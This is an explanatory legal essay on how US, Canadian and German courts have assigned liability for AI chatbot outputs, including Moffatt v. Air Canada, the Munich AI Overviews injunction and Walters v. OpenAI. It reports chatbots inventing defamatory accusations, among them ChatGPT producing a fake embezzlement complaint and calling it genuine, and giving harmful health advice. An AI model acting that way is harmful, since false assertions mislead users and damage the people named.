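# How courts have handled liability for AI outputs before statutes caught up

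## The legal rules courts had before AI

The law on liability for AI outputs determines who must pay when an artificial intelligence system's output, which can be text, a score, a recommendation or a driving action, harms a person. When people began to sue over such harm in the late 2010s, after crashes involving self-driving cars, almost no statutes dealt with it. Later suits over chatbots' false statements, users' suicides and the automated screening of job applicants and tenants have also rested mostly on older law. Much of that law is tort law, which lets injured people claim damages for civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Judges in each US state have largely developed their own version, so the details vary.

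### A wrong dose

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. A software company (the developer) built it, and the pharmacy (the deployer) uses it to answer customers' questions. A customer with a toothache asks how many painkiller tablets she can safely take in a day, and the chatbot gives a number twice the maximum on the bottle. She takes that many for four days and damages her liver. In a similar real case, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that medical advice from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

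Her most obvious claim is negligence. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that she suffered loss as a direct consequence (ACCA, *The tort of negligence*, a guide for accountancy students). Duty is usually easy to prove when a company's conduct creates a foreseeable risk of bodily injury. It is much harder to recover for purely financial or emotional harm, though Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should widen the duty when a model causes such harm by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. Breach depends on what a careful company would have done, which might mean testing the chatbot on dosage questions or sending all of them to a pharmacist. A wrong answer doesn't by itself prove carelessness, and the customer will struggle to find out why the model produced it. In product law,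 the malfunction doctrine partly solves that problem by letting a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if nobody can identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts apply a version of it to negligence.

The customer would also have to prove causation, and she might have taken the extra tablets whatever the chatbot told her. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence claims in several suits against OpenAI to turn on causation. A jury could also find the customer partly at fault because of the label on the bottle. Under comparative fault, if the jury assigned her 30 percent of the responsibility, her damages would fall by 30 percent, and in many states a share above half would leave her with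 nothing.

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness, because a seller must pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), written for members of Congress, she would have to prove that the defendant sold a product commercially, that it had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused her injury. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a single bottle with the wrong pills in it. Every customer used the same chatbot, so she would allege a design defect, and probably a failure to warn about a risk the company knew or should have known about.

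A design can be defective because it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits when a safer design was feasible. Plaintiffs' lawyers often plead both. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises a complaint in which a dead user's parents allege that ChatGPT fell short of consumers' expectations and that OpenAI had feasible alternatives, such as ending conversations about self-harm. The risk-benefit test became more influential in 1998, when the American Law Institute, a private body whose guidance judges often follow, adopted it for design defects. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that this standard is more like negligence than strict liability. Even in a claim labelled "strict liability", the customer may therefore have to show what a safer chatbot would have looked like and what it would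 have cost.

Her third option is misrepresentation, which concerns the statement itself. She must prove that the defendant gave her false information without reasonable care for its truth (or, for fraud, knowing it was false), that she justifiably relied on it, and that her reliance caused the harm. The bottle weakens this claim more than it weakens negligence, because a jury that finds her reliance unjustified must reject the misrepresentation claim altogether. But she had more reason to trust a pharmacy's own website than she would have had to trust a general-purpose chatbot.

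It is still unclear how a court would decide these questions. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of August 2026, the suits it examined over health-related AI were generally at an early stage and had produced no findings on the merits.

### Why words and software were not products

Strict liability applies only to a "product", and the pharmacy's lawyers would first argue that the chatbot isn't one. The classic obstacle to treating it as a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Two mushroom enthusiasts had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher. The trial court gave the publisher summary judgment, a decision without trial because the evidence leaves no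 factual dispute that matters, and the appeals court affirmed.

The judges reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. Product liability law developed around goods such as tires, cars and insecticides, on the rationale that the businesses selling them can best bear the cost of the accidents the products cause. The judges thought that applying strict liability to ideas would frighten authors into silence. The plaintiffs proposed limiting it to books that teach dangerous activities, but the court refused because it saw no workable line between one how-to book and another.

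The plaintiffs' better argument was that several courts had already held that aeronautical charts are products, and that a mushroom encyclopedia, like a chart, describes nature to people doing something risky. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia resembled a book on how to use a compass. A compass can be defective simply because it misdirects its user. The court added in passing that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might belong in the same category as the compass.

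Even with that aside, *Winter* does not settle how to classify a dosage chatbot. The pharmacy can describe the answer as an encyclopedia page written on request. The customer can reply that she entered a question and got back a number, as people do with an instrument, and that the instrument gave a wrong reading. Both descriptions seem fair for products that mix conversation with calculation.

The mushroom hunters also lost their negligence claim. The court held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of the books it publishes, and that a duty to print warnings would impose the same burden. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia. A developer whose own system composed the text will find it harder to argue that it had no part in writing it.

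A second objection was that software is a service rather than a product. Courts that took this view compared software's faults to the failures of a human professional, which are normally judged under negligence. The view has less legal support than its frequent repetition suggests. The case Ayanian cites for it is a 1984 California tax dispute about programs on punch cards. Some courts have since accepted that mass-marketed software can be a product where the alleged harm comes from functions the developer controls. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* illustrates this shift with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 ruling on a chatbot app.

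### Defamation, discrimination and agency

If the same chatbot instead falsely tells a customer that a named pharmacist lost her licence for stealing opioids, the pharmacist's claim is defamation. She must prove a false statement of fact about her, its publication, fault on the defendant's part, and usually harm to her reputation, although many states presume harm when the statement accuses someone of a serious crime. A statement is published if it reaches at least one person other than its subject, so a single customer is enough. If only the pharmacist had typed in her name and read the answer, there would be no publication.

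A private person suing for defamation must generally prove at least negligence. US public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, a much higher standard that the Supreme Court introduced in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; spite is irrelevant. This test of a defendant's state of mind is poorly suited to chatbots, because quite possibly no one at the company knew the statement existed.

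Discrimination law allows some claims without proof of a falsehood or an intent to discriminate. Under the theory of disparate impact, a plaintiff can show discrimination through a neutral practice's unequal effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court accepted this theory for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and for housing in 2015. Suppose an employer's screening program passes 60 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants. A rejected applicant must first prove the gap, usually with statistics, and tie it to a particular practice. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the employer's purpose and that the employer refused to adopt. Software may make this last step more practical,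 because an expert can run the same applicants through an altered version of the program if the court orders the developer to hand the program over.

The employer in that example probably bought the program from someone else, so agency law may apply. An agent is a person or firm to whom another, the principal, has delegated a function. The principal is liable for what the agent does within the authority it granted, or led outsiders to believe it had granted, so a company that hires a recruiter to turn applicants away is responsible for the rejections. The agent generally remains liable for its own torts. Federal employment discrimination statutes also count an employer's agents as employers, which gives an applicant an argument for suing the recruiter directly. The firm that supplies a program can also be an agent, depending on how much of the decision the employer delegated to it. The program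 itself is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense, even if its maker sells it as an "AI agent".

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two American defences come up again and again in these cases. Neither exists in the same form in Canadian or European law.

The central sentence of Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of material that comes from "another information content provider" (U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*). Congress was reacting to court decisions under which a service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed. As the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) recounts, those decisions gave services a reason not to moderate at all, and Congress wanted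 to protect services that tried. Companies remain liable for content they create themselves.

Whether a model's own text is content supplied by others is an open question. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lays out the arguments. In favour of Section 230 protection, a model produces nothing until a user prompts it and draws on text that other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines that display snippets of other websites, and two federal trial courts extended this to automatically suggested search terms. Against protection, a model composes its own sentences and sometimes makes claims that appear nowhere in its training data. Many courts deny protection to a company that materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

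The case against protection looks stronger on the statute's wording. The U.S. Code defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a developer can qualify even if users and websites also contributed. The fact that models recombine existing text doesn't help the developer much either. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, which has never excused a libel. The answer could still vary by output. The defence would be much more plausible if the pharmacy's chatbot had copied its number word for word from a third party's health website than if the model had made the number up. Lower courts have so far reached different conclusions on generative AI, and many of the chatbot suits do not depend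 on Section 230 at all, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

The First Amendment restrains government, but it can also limit a suit between private parties because courts treat an award of damages under state tort law as government action. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, contended that the amendment barred every private tort claim against it because the claims challenged expressive speech. A related argument relies on users' freedom to receive information, which avoids the question of whether software can "speak". Plaintiffs dispute these arguments. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that, in a federal suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues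 that the amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct. Even if the amendment applies to AI output, it does not protect fraud, or defamation where the plaintiff proves the required fault.

### What each stage of a lawsuit proves

A US civil case begins with a complaint, which contains only allegations. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the start. If that fails, the parties enter discovery, in which each can demand documents and testimony from the other. Either side may then seek summary judgment, and any remaining claims go to trial. The parties can settle at any point. News reports tend to call each of these events a win or a loss, though they establish very different things.

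| Outcome | What it establishes | Effect on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss denied | The allegations, if true, could support a claim; nobody is liable yet | Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive |
| Interim order | What the parties must do while the case continues | Usually slight |
| Summary judgment | One side wins on the law because no factual dispute matters | Persuasive if a trial court issued it |
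| Jury verdict | Who wins between these parties, and often how much they get | No precedent; juries give no reasons |
| Appeal decision | Whether the court below applied the law correctly | A published ruling generally binds the courts beneath it |
| Settlement | That the parties preferred a deal to a judgment | No precedent, and often no public terms |

The first row causes the most confusion. When a federal trial court let a suit over Meta's AI advertising tools go ahead in 2026, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter cautioned that the judge had accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no factual findings, and that the decision was not binding. No trial court's ruling binds another court. *Winter* was an appeal decision, but it was still a federal court's interpretation of California tort law, which California's own courts can interpret differently.

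Surviving a motion to dismiss also matters in practice because it gives the plaintiff access to the developer's internal documents and makes the case expensive to defend. Meta tried to appeal immediately after a trial judge refused to dismiss parts of several social media suits under Section 230. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals, holding that the statute is a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued. A company that loses the point early must therefore ordinarily wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will have to pay for long fights over claims that Section 230 ultimately bars, and will take down users' speech to avoid them. AI developers that invoke the statute in federal courts in the Ninth Circuit face the same pressure.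 Some will settle instead of waiting years for an appeal, and each settlement removes a case that might have produced a binding rule.

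## Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI Overviews: output as the company's own statement

Canadian and German courts have no Section 230 to apply, so they have had to decide more directly whether a false statement generated by software is the company's own. A tribunal in British Columbia and a regional court in Munich both held that it is. In British Columbia, a customer who lost money by relying on Air Canada's chatbot sought compensation and had to prove negligence. In Munich, two publishers wanted Google to stop making false statements about them in its AI Overviews, and German law did not require them to prove fault.

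### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, according to a screenshot reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to an Air Canada page stating the opposite rule, that the airline does not consider such requests once travel is complete.

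Moffatt bought a ticket that day for C$794.98 and a return ticket five days later for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent the next months asking for a partial refund. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

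Moffatt brought the claim without a lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. In Canada that tort requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and resulting loss. The duty followed from the relationship between a company and its customer, so it did not matter that the loss was purely financial. There was little doubt that the chatbot's answer was misleading, since it contradicted the airline's policy.

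Air Canada's main defence was that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Press reports often present his description as the airline's own claim. The airline's argument would have failed under ordinary agency law even if a chatbot could be an agent. Rivers rejected the argument more simply, finding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether a customer found it on a static page or in a chat.

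Rivers then found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This is the least developed step in the decision. The airline provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unclear whether a language model wrote the answer. It pointed out only that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. The question would have been harder if the company had shown careful testing and a low error rate.

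The link in the chatbot's answer put the correct information within Moffatt's reach, much as the label on the painkiller bottle did for the customer in the pharmacy example. By the same reasoning as before, Rivers still thought it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not supply a copy of them.

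The airline gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been either, so Rivers used the $380 that Moffatt had heard on the phone. He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. (Two slips in the addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not $1,630.36, and the discounted outbound flight comes to $464.23, not $474.23.)

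This was a final decision on the merits, which few of the American chatbot cases have reached, but it binds no court and carries very little weight as precedent. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* describes the tribunal as the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court. Rivers decided the case under relaxed rules of evidence, on written submissions from a customer and an airline employee. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) nevertheless identifies *Moffatt* and a later German case as a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what chatbots tell customers on their websites. That seems a fair prediction for cases in which the company brings no evidence of care, although Rivers's formal finding was negligence.

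### A publisher described as a scam

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. In January 2026, Google suggested the search term "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam, to people who typed in the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. LG München I (2026), the judgment of the Munich Regional Court I in case 26 O 869/26, includes screenshots of what appeared when they accepted the suggestion.

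On 20 January the overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, such as demanding more money from customers who had already paid. Under a heading about the alleged scam's features, it listed subscription traps, paid digital content that customers could not open, and name changes. It then advised readers not to pay unjustified bills and to be extremely careful. Six days later the same search produced a differently worded overview that also mentioned unexpected invoices after phone calls that may never have happened.

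The publisher and its subsidiary said the model had mixed in information about other companies they had no connection with. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers. Their lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

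The publishers applied for an interim injunction. The court heard the parties on 23 April and granted most of the application on 28 May 2026, but awarded no damages. In such proceedings, applicants only have to make the facts credible rather than prove them fully. The publishers relied partly on a sworn statement that they had no ties to the other companies, and the court therefore treated the accusations as untrue for the purposes of these proceedings.

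The court held that the EU's AI Act, so far as it was in force, only allowed people in the publishers' position to complain to a regulator. EU data protection law did not help the publishers either, because it protects natural persons, not companies. The judges relied instead on the German Civil Code, which dates from 1900, and on constitutional case law that gives companies a right to their business reputation.

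### Why the court called the text Google's own

Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law distinguishes between direct "interferers" with another person's rights, who cause the harm by their own conduct, and indirect ones, who only contribute to harm that someone else causes. Search engines have long counted as indirect interferers. Under a 2018 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, they have to act only after someone notifies them of a specific and obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also applied to AI Overviews, because they automatically display other people's information. It also argued that the publishers' letter had not revealed an obvious violation.

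The Munich court classified Google as a direct interferer. Unlike an ordinary results page, which lists links with short extracts, the overview answered the query with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages, and gave advice. The judges put most weight on the fact that it also contained claims found on none of those pages, including the supposed connection between the publishers and the other companies. The court attributed the results to Google because the company had introduced the model, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms.

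The court also found that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to AI Overviews. The Federal Court of Justice had considered the internet practically unusable without search engines, and had thought it unreasonable to expect them to check pages whose authors they do not know. But people can navigate the web with links alone, so an overview is a convenience. Google can also check its own sentences against the linked pages without contacting anyone. Google's lawyers suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered nothing to support this.

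The court also reasoned that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, people in the publishers' position could be left with no remedy for a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove. The owners of the linked websites never made the statement, so there would be no case against them, and Google would not have to act. This seems to me the strongest part of the judgment, because it doesn't depend on whether a summary looks more like a list or an article.

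For similar reasons, the court refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives companies that host other people's content. American courts face much the same issue under Section 230.

The ruling does not settle whether Google would lose against someone who goes to court without warning it first, so on this point it is narrower than headlines about "direct liability" suggest. The judges wrote that one might consider requiring Google to examine an overview only after someone has complained about it. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not checked the text against its sources.

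The court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight. It classed some of the accusations, such as the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which German law protects even when they are harsh. But these opinions were based on false factual claims, and an algorithm had generated them without anyone at Google holding them. The judges therefore regarded the overviews mainly as business activity and gave the publishers' reputation priority. For seriously damaging factual claims, German law requires the defendant to show that they are true, whereas an American plaintiff would usually have to show that they are false. Google submitted negative customer reviews, but the court held that complaints by unknown users did not establish the facts.

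### Readers who could have checked

Google also argued that sensible users know they cannot blindly trust AI-generated information and can check it through the links. The court accepted that users could check but did not think this excused Google. German courts already hold newspapers liable for a front-page headline that is false when read alone, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges applied the same rule to a self-contained overview. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link, which fits badly with how Google promotes it.

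The overviews contained no warning that they might be wrong. A menu behind three dots opened a box with information about the source, but the judges saw nothing in the text itself that would prompt a reader to check it. The court therefore rejected a defence based on what users supposedly know about AI, but did not decide whether a prominent disclaimer would have helped. A disclaimer would probably offer little protection in Germany, given the reasoning about headlines. A Georgia court gave OpenAI's warnings much more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which the next section covers.

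The injunction forbids Google to make or spread eight listed claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary in the way the overviews did. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the court can order managers detained if Google does not pay. The order also reaches beyond Germany because other EU states must recognise it.

The court refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned an alleged partnership with a debt collector, which the judges did not find damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The other concerned the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions dishonestly and then sent in debt collectors. The judges said neither overview contained this claim. That is puzzling, because the last line of the first overview describes a "known scheme" in almost exactly those words.

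Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no published decision on an appeal. Even if the ruling survives, it cannot lead to a precedent from the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for such disputes, because German procedure does not allow interim injunction cases to go there. For that court to rule, Google and the publishers would have to litigate the dispute again in full proceedings.

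### Other German rulings

On 23 September 2025, eight months before the Munich judgment, a Hamburg court made an interim order against Elon Musk's company xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly through its account on the social network X. In August 2025 Grok replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any public money. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account. It also rejected the idea that users discount what an AI writes, since Grok described its own answers as based on facts. The order supports Munich's conclusion but is weak authority, because the court issued it without an oral hearing, xAI submitted nothing about whether the claim was true, and the judges discussed the AI in three short paragraphs.

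A judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm of 12 May 2026 is the most useful comparison, because the defendant disputed in detail that its chatbot's statements were attributable to it. The chatbot, on the website of a cosmetic treatment company called Aesthetify, told visitors that the two doctors running the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though they had never completed that training. A consumer association sued under the law against misleading advertising. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could reconstruct why it had given the answer, that an outside firm had built it, and that its source texts contained no such claim.

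The court decided that the chatbot was just a tool Aesthetify used to communicate with customers. It relied on a 2021 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice had treated contracts generated by software as the conduct of the company offering the software. The judges inferred that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot from how easily it had stopped the false answers after the association complained. Under this judgment, a deployer cannot avoid responsibility by showing that a separate developer built the system. The Munich and Hamburg courts did not have to consider that situation because Google and xAI both developed and deployed their systems.

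Hamm's ruling was a judgment after a full hearing, not an interim order, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not yet final in June. An appeal would be the most likely route to a ruling from the highest court on who is liable for a chatbot's statements.

Vetrugno also cites a Frankfurt decision of September 2025 that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle under competition law, and concludes that the German courts are converging. A Berlin judgment of 1 June 2026 complicates that conclusion. A perfume company objected to overviews that named its brands next to cheaper imitations. The court decided that Google was not itself using the trademarks, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). The overviews largely reflected the ordinary search results, with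 a link for each statement, and users would not take them for Google's own advertising. Unlike defamation law, trademark law requires use in a company's own commercial communication, so the two rulings are compatible. SKW Schwarz draws from them the rule of thumb that a company is more likely to be liable for a text the further the text departs from its sources.

The Munich ruling is therefore not an outlier in Germany, but the decisions supporting it are recent and mostly from trial courts. No German court in these cases awarded damages for harm caused by a false answer.

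### Why an injunction needs no proof of fault

German law, like Canadian law, usually requires intent or negligence for damages, but a German court can order someone to stop causing harm without finding either. This rule comes from property law, where an owner can demand that a neighbour remove an interference even if the neighbour was not careless, and courts have extended it to reputation. LG München I asked only whether Google had caused an unlawful interference and whether it might happen again. A publisher seeking such an injunction does not have to find out who trained the model, what tests they ran or what anyone at Google knew. An American court would be very unlikely to grant one before a final judgment, because it would treat the order as a prior restraint on speech.

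German courts presume a risk of repetition once an unlawful statement has appeared. The normal way to remove that risk is to sign a declaration promising to pay a penalty for each repeat. Google had not signed one. It argued instead that machine learning had since changed the overviews and that the offending text no longer appeared. The court answered that, even on Google's account, no one could rule out that the algorithms would produce the statements again. Similarly, Aesthetify had repaired its chatbot but had not given a declaration, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* also recounts.

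An injunction is harder for Google to comply with than for a newspaper, which can delete the article and tell its staff not to print the claim again. Google has no single article to delete, because the searches of 20 January, 26 January and 10 February each produced a new text with overlapping accusations. German courts also generally treat a restatement with the same core meaning as a violation, so Google has to prevent the model from making the same claims in different words.

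The simplest solution, and probably the safest for a single complainant, is to show no overview when a search contains the publisher's name. But this also removes accurate overviews, and it misses searches that describe the company without naming it. Aesthetify used a narrower method, instructing its chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and adding a filter that removed the word from answers. This can work when the falsehood depends on one protected title, but an accusation of fraud can be worded in many ways. A filter that blocked "dubious" near the publisher's name would also have blocked the corrected overview, which used the word to warn readers about a different company.

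Google could have a second model compare each draft with the list of forbidden claims and reject any draft that implies one of them. The second model would catch paraphrases that a word filter misses, but it would also make errors. It would have to distinguish "customers fall into subscription traps", which the court banned, from "some customers complain about cancelling subscriptions", which may well be true.

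The judges suggested checking overviews against the linked pages. This would probably have caught the invented connection to other companies, because no source supported it. It also protects people who have not yet complained, which a list of banned claims does not. But it would not catch a falsehood that appears in a source. The court held Google responsible even for accusations that may have come from customer reviews, reasoning that Google had reformulated them as its own statements. A faithful summary of a false review could therefore still violate the injunction.

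Retraining the model is less reliable for this purpose. It can make a false association less likely, but the model also reads web pages at the time of the search and can make the same mistake from them. Whatever method Google chooses, it would need to keep running many versions of the relevant searches, because one clean result is little evidence that the next will be clean.

An absolute ban may be impossible to obey fully, because no technique can guarantee that the claim will never return. But under German law, a court can impose the fine only if Google is at fault for the breach, at least through negligence, and the Hamm judges wrote the fault requirement into their order. If an accusation reappears, Google's records of its filters, tests and response times will therefore be important evidence, although they were irrelevant to whether the court could issue the injunction. Any fine would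 go to the state, and the publishers would have to bring a separate claim and prove fault to recover lost sales.

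## Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google: fault for false statements about people

Unlike the Munich publishers, an American who sues over a false statement normally seeks damages and must prove fault. In May 2025 a Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. In July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss a similar suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. The two courts disagreed less than it appears, because the Georgia judge ruled on evidence and the Delaware judge had only a complaint.

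### The invented lawsuit

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a foundation board member who edits a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out the exchange prompt by prompt.

Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read the document. When he sent the link again, it produced a summary in which an unnamed treasurer had embezzled money from the foundation. When he sent it a third time, ChatGPT named the treasurer as Mark Walters. Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT supplied a full complaint against Walters, with a case number from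 an unrelated suit. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the foundation had not sued him.

Riehl and Walters had been friends for more than a decade. Riehl searched for news of the scandal, found none, and called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. By then about an hour and a half had passed. Riehl never published the accusation, and when he and Walters entered the same prompts the next day, ChatGPT did not repeat it.

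Walters sued in June 2023. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue without giving reasons, and the parties went on to discovery. OpenAI then based its motion for summary judgment largely on what Riehl and Walters had said under oath.

### Whether anyone took it as fact

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient to end the case. The first was that ChatGPT's output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* attributes Cason's finding to four facts: ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document, OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccuracies, Riehl had a copy of the real complaint,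 and he quickly recognised the answer as a fabrication.

According to the extracts in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Cason asked what a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would have concluded. Very few readers are in that position. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant does not have a court file to check the answer against, and has not known the applicant for ten years, as Riehl had known Walters.

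The evidence about Riehl was also more mixed than the ruling suggests. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted testimony in which Riehl called the text "very convincing" and said he had begun to suspect his friend. Riehl wondered whether ChatGPT had found a second lawsuit in nonpublic files. He also disbelieved its statement that it had no internet access, because its later answers implied that it did.

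Cason reasoned that a user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. But people usually verify an accusation because they think it may be true. On summary judgment, a court must also view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion. There was a respectable argument for letting a jury decide what Riehl believed.

Before the ruling, a New York University law clinic warned Cason against treating the disclaimers as decisive. Its brief, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), supported neither side. The clinic cited a Georgia case in which a defendant had denied making an accusation while in effect making it, and the court went by the plain meaning of the words. It also pointed out that ChatGPT first answered that it could not read the document, then that it could, and later called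 the invented complaint genuine, contradicting its own warning. A user who sees a general caution under the text box and a specific assurance in the answer may reasonably trust the assurance.

Cason nevertheless gave the warnings a lot of weight. Goldman observes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, this kind of litigation is over. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks it will become harder to assume that readers disbelieve AI output as people use AI in everyday and professional decisions. Some of the facts that helped OpenAI are also out of date. Riehl used GPT-3.5, which could not search the web and had little training data about events after 2021. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their answers, so users have less reason to suspect that a recent lawsuit is invented.

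### Whether knowing about errors in general is fault

Cason's second ground was that OpenAI had been neither negligent nor guilty of actual malice. This ground concerns OpenAI's conduct, so it does not depend on what Riehl believed.

Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all while knowing that it would invent facts. Cason answered that this rule would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took. Georgia courts compare a publisher's conduct with the skill and care that members of its profession normally exercise, and Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. OpenAI's expert testified, as the law firm Benesch recounts, that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut him.

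Walters failed to prove negligence, so a better-prepared plaintiff might still succeed. Comparing OpenAI with the rest of its industry favours the company because, as Goldman notes, OpenAI largely sets the standard that courts would then apply to it. Musser and colleagues proposed a different test for negligence, in which a court could borrow from product liability law to assess how a company designed its model, and from agency law to assess how it supervised the model after release. Walters could have challenged the design by asking why ChatGPT did not keep refusing to summarise a link it could not open. A safer alternative was not hard to imagine, since ChatGPT had refused the first time.

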